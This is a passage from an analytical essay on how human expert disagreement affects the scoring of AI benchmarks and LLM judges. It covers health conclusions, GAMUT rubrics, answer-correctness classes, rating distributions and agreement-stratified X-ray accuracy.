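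In a more informative follow-up, Hwang and colleagues showed the experts 151 passages from the ten questions with the largest disagreements in each condition. The experts and the judge had rated the relevance of these passages differently. The experts also saw the judge's reasoning where it was available. They could keep their own verdict, switch to the judge's or call the difference subjective.

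Near-experts and deep experts both kept their verdicts only 15% to 17% of the time. When they changed them, near-experts were more likely than deep experts to switch to the judge's view, and deep experts were more likely to call the matter subjective, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.004).

These choices affect how we should read a judge's error rate. Suppose an expert and a judge disagree on 30 of 100 passages. With the expert as the reference, the judge's accuracy is 70%. If the expert reconsiders and keeps only 16% of their disputed verdicts, about 5 of the 30 disagreements are clear errors by the judge. The other 25 are either the expert's mistakes or cases where both verdicts are acceptable.

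However, switching doesn't prove that the judge was right. The experts read an argument for the judge's verdict and none for their own, and people who know less about a topic are probably easier to persuade with any argument, good or bad. The researchers could test this by also showing experts passages on which they had agreed with the judge, with a plausible argument for the opposite verdict. If near-experts often switched on those too, their switches would be weak evidence that their original verdicts were wrong.

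The deep experts' answer makes sense when they wrote the question themselves. Someone who asks how to compress a language model may not need a paragraph on the history of compression, but can see that a newcomer would want it. Knowing more about the subject doesn't settle whether the paragraph is relevant, because that depends on the reader. Hwang and colleagues therefore recommend true domain experts for checking detailed content, and suggest that near-experts may be a better reference when the answers are meant for general users.

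Experts also weighed the qualities of a report differently. One expert's overall preferences mostly followed relevance and coverage, while another's depended heavily on citations. Two experts agreed on which of two reports was better only 55.0% of the time. Agreement rose to 73.1% when one report came from a strong system and the other from a weak one, so some of the disagreement came from comparing reports of similar quality.

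A much larger study of grant applications suggests that reviewers' measurable characteristics explain only a little of their disagreement. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. It tested expertise, experience, research area and several other factors, and found mostly small effects.

### Two doctors, two rounds and a third doctor

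*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, June 2026) describes a benchmark of more than 9,000 health questions from Cochrane reviews, which assess all the relevant studies on a medical question. A model writes its own conclusion, and a program splits it into single facts. The paper also reports how well two doctors agreed when they labelled new material after discussing their differences.

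Jung and colleagues measure coverage against the facts in the review's conclusion. Their precision score is the share of the model's facts that the review supports, multiplied by one minus the share that the review contradicts. If one doctor judges that the review supports six of a model's ten facts and contradicts one, precision is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If a second doctor agrees on the six supported facts but thinks the contradicted one is merely unsupported, precision becomes 0.60.

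To build a reference set for testing LLM judges, two doctors labelled facts relating to five model-written conclusions. They then discussed their disagreements, refined the guidelines and labelled facts relating to eight more.

| Task | Round | Facts | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 50 | 64.0% | 0.423 |
| Precision | 2 | 79 | 72.2% | 0.569 |
| Coverage | 1 | 46 | 78.3% | 0.547 |
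| Coverage | 2 | 73 | 86.3% | 0.684 |

The second round used new facts, so the doctors couldn't just repeat answers they had already settled. The improvement is plausible, but the numbers alone don't establish it. Raw agreement rose by only about 8 points on each task, with margins of error of roughly 17 points for precision and 14 for coverage, and the second batch may also have been easier.

After each round, a third doctor independently settled the remaining disagreements. Judging by the agreement rates, this doctor alone decided 40 of the 129 precision labels, nearly a third, and 20 of the 119 coverage labels. The LLM judge that Jung and colleagues chose agreed with the individual doctors about as well as the doctors agreed with each other, with an average kappa of 0.512 for precision and 0.695 for coverage.

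On the benchmark, GPT-6.1 Sol reached an F1 of 0.411 when the researchers blocked access to the Cochrane reviews, while the review authors' own conclusions, submitted as if a model had written them, scored 0.95. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.95 isn't an independent human baseline. A second team of reviewers would surely score lower, because they would choose different details to report, much as physicians' answers leave out points from other physicians' rubrics.

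This benchmark scores coverage and precision separately, which could have helped the cancer study. Longer conclusions generally had higher coverage but lower precision, and length alone didn't improve F1.

### Does discussion find a better answer?

A higher kappa after discussion could mean that the doctors corrected each other's mistakes, or that they adopted the same mistaken reading. *DeliChess* (2026), a dataset of conversations about chess puzzles, gives an extreme example of high agreement that shows little. Trainee annotators labelled 34 messages, then saw the reference labels and revised their own. Their average kappa with the reference rose from 0.494 to 0.884, but the paper warns that the second figure measures only how the trainees responded to seeing the reference.

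Discussion is easier to test on questions with known answers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), lay people read debates between two AI systems about little-known technologies and decided which side was right. The most accurate way to combine several people's judgments was a weighted vote, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Group discussion did less well. When language models were the judges, no group method helped significantly. In panels of similar judges, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one. In diverse panels, the opposite was true.

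Some evidence points the other way. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), AI reviewers rated material alone, discussed it in groups and then rated it again privately. Each group's consensus was closer to human reviewers' verdicts than the average of its members' first ratings. The private ratings improved too, so the reviewers weren't just conforming to the group in public. However, the gain over a group's starting average was small, and human experts may not discuss things the way models do.

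Research on grant panels suggests a better test of discussion, which is whether separate panels reach the same conclusion. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* cites earlier studies that found discussion reduced disagreement within a panel without making the final score more reliable. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion changes whether a proposal gets funded in only 10% to 13% of cases. If two panels each agree internally but reach different conclusions, discussion has produced agreement without finding a better answer.

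Jung and colleagues could run this test with two more doctors. Each pair would label the same facts and discuss them without the other pair, and the researchers would compare the two pairs' final labels. If discussion helps doctors see what the review supports, agreement should rise between the pairs as well as within them. I expect that to happen fairly often here, because one doctor can point to a sentence in the review that the other missed. I expect it less for relevance, where there may be no such sentence.

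The cancer researchers suggest that a Delphi panel, in which experts revise their answers over several rounds after seeing the group's responses, might have refined their references and increased agreement. But their experts mostly made different points that didn't contradict each other, so there was often nothing to resolve. If a panel kept only the points every expert had made, the reference set in the earlier example would shrink to point 1, and the model's F1 would be 33%, half its score against the merged list.

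## Benchmarks that accept more than one good answer

A merged list keeps every expert's points but requires a model to find them all, while a consensus set drops most of them. Some newer benchmarks are designed to avoid this choice. Their builders state how many points are enough, sort answers by how they relate to the reference, or publish the experts' disagreement along with the verdict.

### Asking for enough instead of everything

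If a question asks which traditional dishes use a certain ingredient, and the benchmark's builders know of seven, two people who each name a different pair may both have answered well, but each covers only 29% of the full list. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with GAMUT, a benchmark from Meta. Its questions are ones that people wearing smart glasses might ask about what they see.

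A GAMUT rubric starts as a structured description of a good answer. Each part of the answer is one of five types: a single fact, a strict list (every item is necessary), a flexible list (any sufficient number of items will do), a process with ordered steps, or a relationship between two things. Each part is also labelled "answer-critical", "valuable" or "context", from most to least important. Fixed rules then turn the description into simple checks, because LLM judges are more consistent on narrow checks than on complicated instructions. For a question about how to cook jollof rice, each step gets its own check, and another check covers their order.

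The rules turn an answer-critical list of seven dishes into one answer-critical check ("mention at least 2 of the following") and seven valuable checks, one per dish. Answer-critical checks make up 60% of the score, valuable ones 30% and context 10%. If a rubric has no context checks, the other two groups share that 10%. The table gives the scores for a rubric covering only these seven dishes, assuming the 10% is split in proportion to the other two groups' weights.

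| Dishes in the answer | Coverage of the seven | GAMUT score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 from the list | 29% | 76% |
| 4 from the list | 57% | 86% |
| All 7 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 good ones that aren't on the list | 0% | 0% |

The minimum removes most of the penalty for a short but good answer. However, the score in the last row is the same under both methods, because a flexible list is still a merged list and a good eighth dish earns no credit. Experts can also disagree about how many dishes are enough, instead of which ones belong on the list, and the builders' choice of minimum has a large effect on the score. Under a rubric that required three dishes, an answer with two would score 43% if the judge gave half credit for the main check, and 10% if it gave none.

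GAMUT has 1,813 questions, and 86% of them have at least one flexible list. Of the 14 models Chen and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest with 58.7%, followed by Gemini 3 Flash with 57.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 with 53.1%. When the researchers reworded the questions to name the object, so that models didn't have to recognise it, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose to 73.7%. Companies have released stronger models since, so the best achievable score is probably above 58.7% today.

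Gemini 3.1 Pro also drafted the questions and rubrics and judged the answers. When Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge instead, the ranking was identical and no score changed by more than 1.8 points, which is good evidence that Gemini didn't favour itself as a judge. But both judges used the same rubrics, so this doesn't test whether Gemini gained an advantage by drafting them. People revised the drafts and checked them against web sources, but a model asked to name dishes may still give the ones it listed when drafting the rubric. The researchers could test this by having another company's model draft new rubrics for a sample of the questions.

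A third judge, Qwen3-VL 235B, gave scores about 4 to 11 points higher than Gemini's. Flexible grading alone therefore doesn't make scores comparable, and anyone quoting a GAMUT score should name the judge.

### Right answers that don't match the reference

Short questions can have several right answers too. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual right-or-wrong verdict with eight classes. The table lists them from best to worst for one of the paper's examples, "Name three cities in Europe", assuming the reference answer is "Paris, Rome and Madrid". The first three classes are meant to be about equally good. The last column shows the average score, out of 100, from the paper's automatic metric (CAP) for answers that people had put in each class.

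| Class | Example | Average CAP score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Paris, Rome and Madrid | 98.6 |
| Equivalent | The capitals of France, Italy and Spain | 86.8 |
| Alternative but correct | Vienna, Oslo and Lisbon | 31.7 |
| Correct with valid extras | Paris, Rome and Madrid, which are all capitals | 49.9 |
| Partial | Paris and Rome | 78.0 |
| Correct with false extras | Paris, Rome, Madrid and Cairo | 38.5 |
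| Wrong | Cairo, Lima and Tokyo | 14.6 |
| Contradictory | Europe has no cities | 4.2 |

The researchers had people classify three models' answers to about 1,000 questions. These classes are useful even without the metric, because we can use the published counts to calculate each model's accuracy under different definitions of "correct".

| Classes that count as correct | GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
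|---|---|---|---|
| Exact and equivalent | 38% | 34% | 32% |
| The same, plus alternative answers | 61% | 59% | 42% |
| The same, plus answers with valid extras | 83% | 81% | 53% |

The answers are the same in every row. GPT-4o's accuracy more than doubles from the first row to the last, and Qwen's lead over Gemini grows from 3 points to 28. Qwen's lead grows partly because Gemini gave far more partial answers, which don't count in any row.

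These figures probably exaggerate how common alternative answers are. The questions come from multiple-choice tests, and removing the options often leaves a question with several right answers. Only one person classified each answer, and the models are old. Even so, about a quarter of GPT-4o's answers were correct but differed from the reference, and a strict match with one reference would have marked them wrong.

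CAP is less successful than the classes at recognising alternative answers. It first turns the question and each answer into a statement, such as "Paris, Rome and Madrid are three cities in Europe". A language model then estimates the probability that one statement implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. Each direction gets a score D, which is the probability of "implies" plus 0.3 times the probability of "neither". The final score is

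CAP = 0.85 × D(reference → answer) + 0.15 × D(answer → reference)

Suppose the model gives each verdict with full confidence and uses only the two statements. The reference implies the partial answer "Paris and Rome", but the partial answer doesn't imply the reference, so CAP is 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.90. For "Vienna, Oslo and Lisbon", neither statement implies the other, so CAP is 0.30. The correct answer with different cities therefore scores a third as much as the incomplete one. The average scores in the first table, 31.7 and 78.0, are fairly close to these predictions.

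In the main test, on 7,827 answers, CAP's scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the intended order of the classes, compared with 0.27 for the best of five older metrics. CAP put 4 of 25 pairs of classes in the wrong order, and that metric put 9. This is a clear improvement, but the comparison didn't include an LLM judge, which would usually account for facts such as Vienna being in Europe. Yotkova and colleagues avoided LLM judges because they cost more and give less reproducible results, but for questions with many right answers, that saving doesn't seem worth it.

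### Letting wrong answers through

GAMUT penalizes contradictions, which partly addresses the common objection that flexible grading rewards wrong answers along with unusual right ones. The judge gives an answer 1 point for meeting a check, half a point for partially meeting it, 0 for omitting the content and −2 for contradicting it. A contradiction also counts as two checks in the total. An answer that meets three of four equally important checks therefore scores 75% if it omits the fourth, but (3 − 2) / (3 + 2) = 20% if it contradicts the fourth.

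But a false statement lowers the score only if it conflicts with a check. A model could name all seven dishes, add ten that don't contain the ingredient, and still get full marks for the list. GAMUT was designed to measure completeness, not to catch these errors. A separate precision score, like the one Jung and colleagues used for health conclusions, would catch most of the wrong dishes.

On average, CAP scored correct answers with a false addition higher than alternative correct answers (38.5 points against 31.7). A user who set a pass mark of 35 would therefore tend to accept "Paris, Rome, Madrid and Cairo" and reject "Vienna, Oslo and Lisbon". A separate class for alternative answers doesn't help if the metric still compares every answer with one reference.

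### Keeping the disagreement in the score

Instead of deciding which answers are acceptable, a builder can record how much people disagree about them. Sedláček, Barahona and colleagues (2025), in *ORCA*, did this for questions about sound recordings. Two of their examples have similar average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5:

- One question asks which instruments are prominent. The reference answer is trumpets, trombones and tubas, and the model's answer leaves out the tubas. Five people rated it 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4, an average of 3.4.
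- Another asks what creates a humorous contrast in the recording, an aggressive drum solo. The reference mentions a contrast between instrument and genre, while the model describes serious music and a playful clown. Four people rated it 1, 3, 3 and 5, an average of 3.0.

If one rater had been absent, the first average would have been between 3.25 and 3.5, but the second could have been from 2.3 to 3.7. Readers would not see this difference if a benchmark published only averages.

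ORCA is a language model that grades an answer using the question, the reference and an explanation of the reference. One version predicts a distribution of ratings, which can be narrow when people would agree, wide when they wouldn't, or peaked at both ends when they would split between high and low ratings. It predicted a variance of 0.4 for the instruments, where the actual variance was 0.3, and 1.7 for the drum solo, where the actual variance was 2.7.

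The researchers collected 9,663 usable ratings of 3,699 answers from 15 audio models. ORCA's predicted average correlated at 0.91 with the human average, and at 0.85 on benchmarks it hadn't seen in training. Its predicted variance is harder to test because each answer had only 2.6 ratings on average, and two or three people can easily agree by chance on an answer that would divide a larger group.

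Sedláček and colleagues tried to separate faulty questions from real disagreement. Raters could flag an unclear question, a wrong reference or a poor explanation, and the researchers reviewed the flagged items. For the first two benchmarks, they corrected many items and discarded 3,150 ratings. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.59 on the discarded ratings and 0.82 on the rest. Because raters could also flag an item as ambiguous, the filtering probably removed some real disagreement along with the errors. ORCA may therefore underestimate how much people would disagree about a new, unfiltered set of questions.

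Some uses need a single decision, such as content moderation, where a moderator has to remove a post or leave it up and a distribution of opinions doesn't settle which. Bates, Glockner and colleagues (2025) give this reason in *CONSPIRED* for keeping adjudicated labels as the main reference set of their dataset, which marks patterns of conspiracy thinking in online articles. They also publish each annotator's original labels, so other researchers can study the disagreement or calculate a reference-sensitivity band.

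One passage in the dataset calls global warming a "money making scheme" that made Al Gore and friends billionaires. Suppose annotator A marks only extreme suspicion of official accounts, annotator B also marks an assumption of evil motives, and the adjudicator sides with A. A model that marks both patterns has an F1 of 67% on this passage against the adjudicated label and 100% against B's. A user who saw only the adjudicated label would think the model had made a mistake, and would need all three labels to see that a trained annotator had made the same choice.

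The adjudicated labels are also open to dispute. One researcher settled the disagreements, and when a second relabelled 31 passages without seeing the result, alpha between them was only 0.52. Measured against the adjudicated set, the annotators' labels had an average F1 of 62.3% for finding every pattern and 69.7% for the main pattern alone. The best model reached 43.4% and 60.6%. The adjudicator had started from the annotators' labels and kept those they agreed on, so a newcomer with the same training would probably score lower than what Bates and colleagues call the human ceiling. The real gap between models and people may therefore be smaller.

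### Reporting accuracy by level of agreement

Builders can also keep a single reference label and report accuracy separately for items on which the experts agreed and items on which they were divided. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, argue for this with a simple model. If 60% of experts choose the majority's label on each item, another expert with the same tendencies can expect to score about 60% against that label. The expert's chance of scoring at least 80% on 100 such items is about 1 in 60,000. If 90% choose the majority's label, the chance is 99%. On yes/no questions, tossing a coin will score about 50% in both cases. The expert's expected lead over the coin is 40 points when 90% choose the majority's label but only 10 when 60% do, so a test made up mostly of disputed items barely separates expert answers from guesses.

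The researchers tested this on 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists had labelled each one, and the majority label was used as the reference. The table compares three other radiologists with Gemini 3 at spotting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers.

| Radiologists behind the reference label | X-rays | Radiologists' F1 | Gemini 3's F1 | Radiologists' accuracy | Gemini 3's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
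| 3 of 5 | 50 | 72% | 75% | 67% | 62% |
| 4 of 5 | 105 | 93% | 86% | 90% | 77% |
| 5 of 5 | 345 | 98% | 76% | 98% | 72% |
| All X-rays | 500 | 93% | 78% | 93% | 72% |

On the clear cases, the radiologists' F1 was 22 points higher than Gemini's. On the most disputed ones, Gemini was slightly ahead on F1, but the radiologists were 5 points ahead on accuracy. Elangovan and colleagues describe this as models outperforming radiologists where the labels are uncertain, but that depends on the metric. Answering "yes" often tends to raise F1 here, because the reference answer is "yes" for 58% of these 50 X-rays. Someone who answered "yes" every time would have an F1 of 73%, about the same as the radiologists.

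Separating the groups can also leave too few cases to support a conclusion. For an enlarged heart, Gemini 3 was only 2 F1 points behind the radiologists overall but 35 points behind on the X-rays with full agreement. Only 6 of those 162 X-rays had an enlarged heart according to the reference, so a few mistakes could account for most of the gap. The accuracy gap was 7 points. Elangovan and colleagues recommend publishing the number of items in each group and the share that are positive.

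The simple model describes another expert well, but I don't think it limits what an AI model can score, as the researchers suggest it does. Suppose each radiologist has a 60% chance of seeing a device in a blurry image. A majority of five will see it 68% of the time. An AI model that always outputs "yes" for such images will match the majority 68% of the time, while another radiologist will match it 54% of the time. An AI model can therefore beat individual experts on disputed items by learning to predict the majority answer, without being better at reading the images.

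The main practical objection is the cost of collecting several labels per item, which builders need to sort items by agreement. Two labels are hardly enough, because two people guessing at random on a yes/no question will agree half the time, while five will all agree only 6% of the time. Adding an adjudicator when two experts disagree doesn't solve this. Elangovan and colleagues treat the adjudicator's verdict as one more opinion, since a different adjudicator might have chosen the other side.

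They consider multiple labels almost mandatory when experts score low, and for yes/no tasks they distrust conclusions based on overall scores below 80%. A builder could therefore save money by having a few extra experts label a random sample first, and paying for more labels on the full set only if those experts often disagree with the reference. Builders who do this should still publish the overall score so that readers can compare it with earlier results.

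### Clearer rubrics don't always help

Flexible rubrics give judges more to interpret, so an obvious next step is to rewrite the parts that confuse them. Han and Kim (2026) tested this in *Agreement Without Alignment* with five LLM judges from three companies. They divided existing rubrics into clauses and found the ones on which the judges disagreed most. They then had Claude Opus 5.5, one of the five judges, rewrite those clauses using the judges' explanations but no human ratings. As a control, the researchers made the same kind of edit to an equal number of randomly chosen clauses from the rest of the rubric.

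The table gives the change from the original rubric. The first column of results uses Krippendorff's alpha. The second uses a different measure for each dataset, so its rows aren't comparable with one another.

| Dataset | Agreement among the judges | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval (news summaries) | +0.069 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | −0.012 | −0.023 |
| USR (chat about given facts) | +0.027 | +0.005 |

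Only the rise on SummEval met the standard that Han and Kim had set in advance. Alpha was also 0.074 higher there than with the control edits, so editing the rubric does not by itself explain the rise. Yet the judges' agreement with the three experts who had rated the summaries did not improve. The 95% interval for that change runs from −0.037 to +0.021, so a small improvement is possible but a large one is unlikely. On all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly lower after editing the disputed clauses than after editing randomly chosen ones, although each difference could be due to chance.

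One explanation is that a rewritten clause gives the judges a shared reading that the experts did not intend. Suppose a rubric asks whether a summary includes the important information. Some judges might look for the main event and others for its consequences. If the rewrite tells them all to look for the main event, they will agree more with each other. But if the experts cared about the consequences, the judges who used to look for those will now agree less with the experts.

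Clarifying a rubric may still help despite this result, since nobody asked the experts what the disputed clauses meant. A fairer test would have the experts write or approve the new wording, then measure the judges' agreement with ratings from other experts who hadn't seen it. If the experts can't agree on the wording, the builder has found a real disagreement and should keep both readings.
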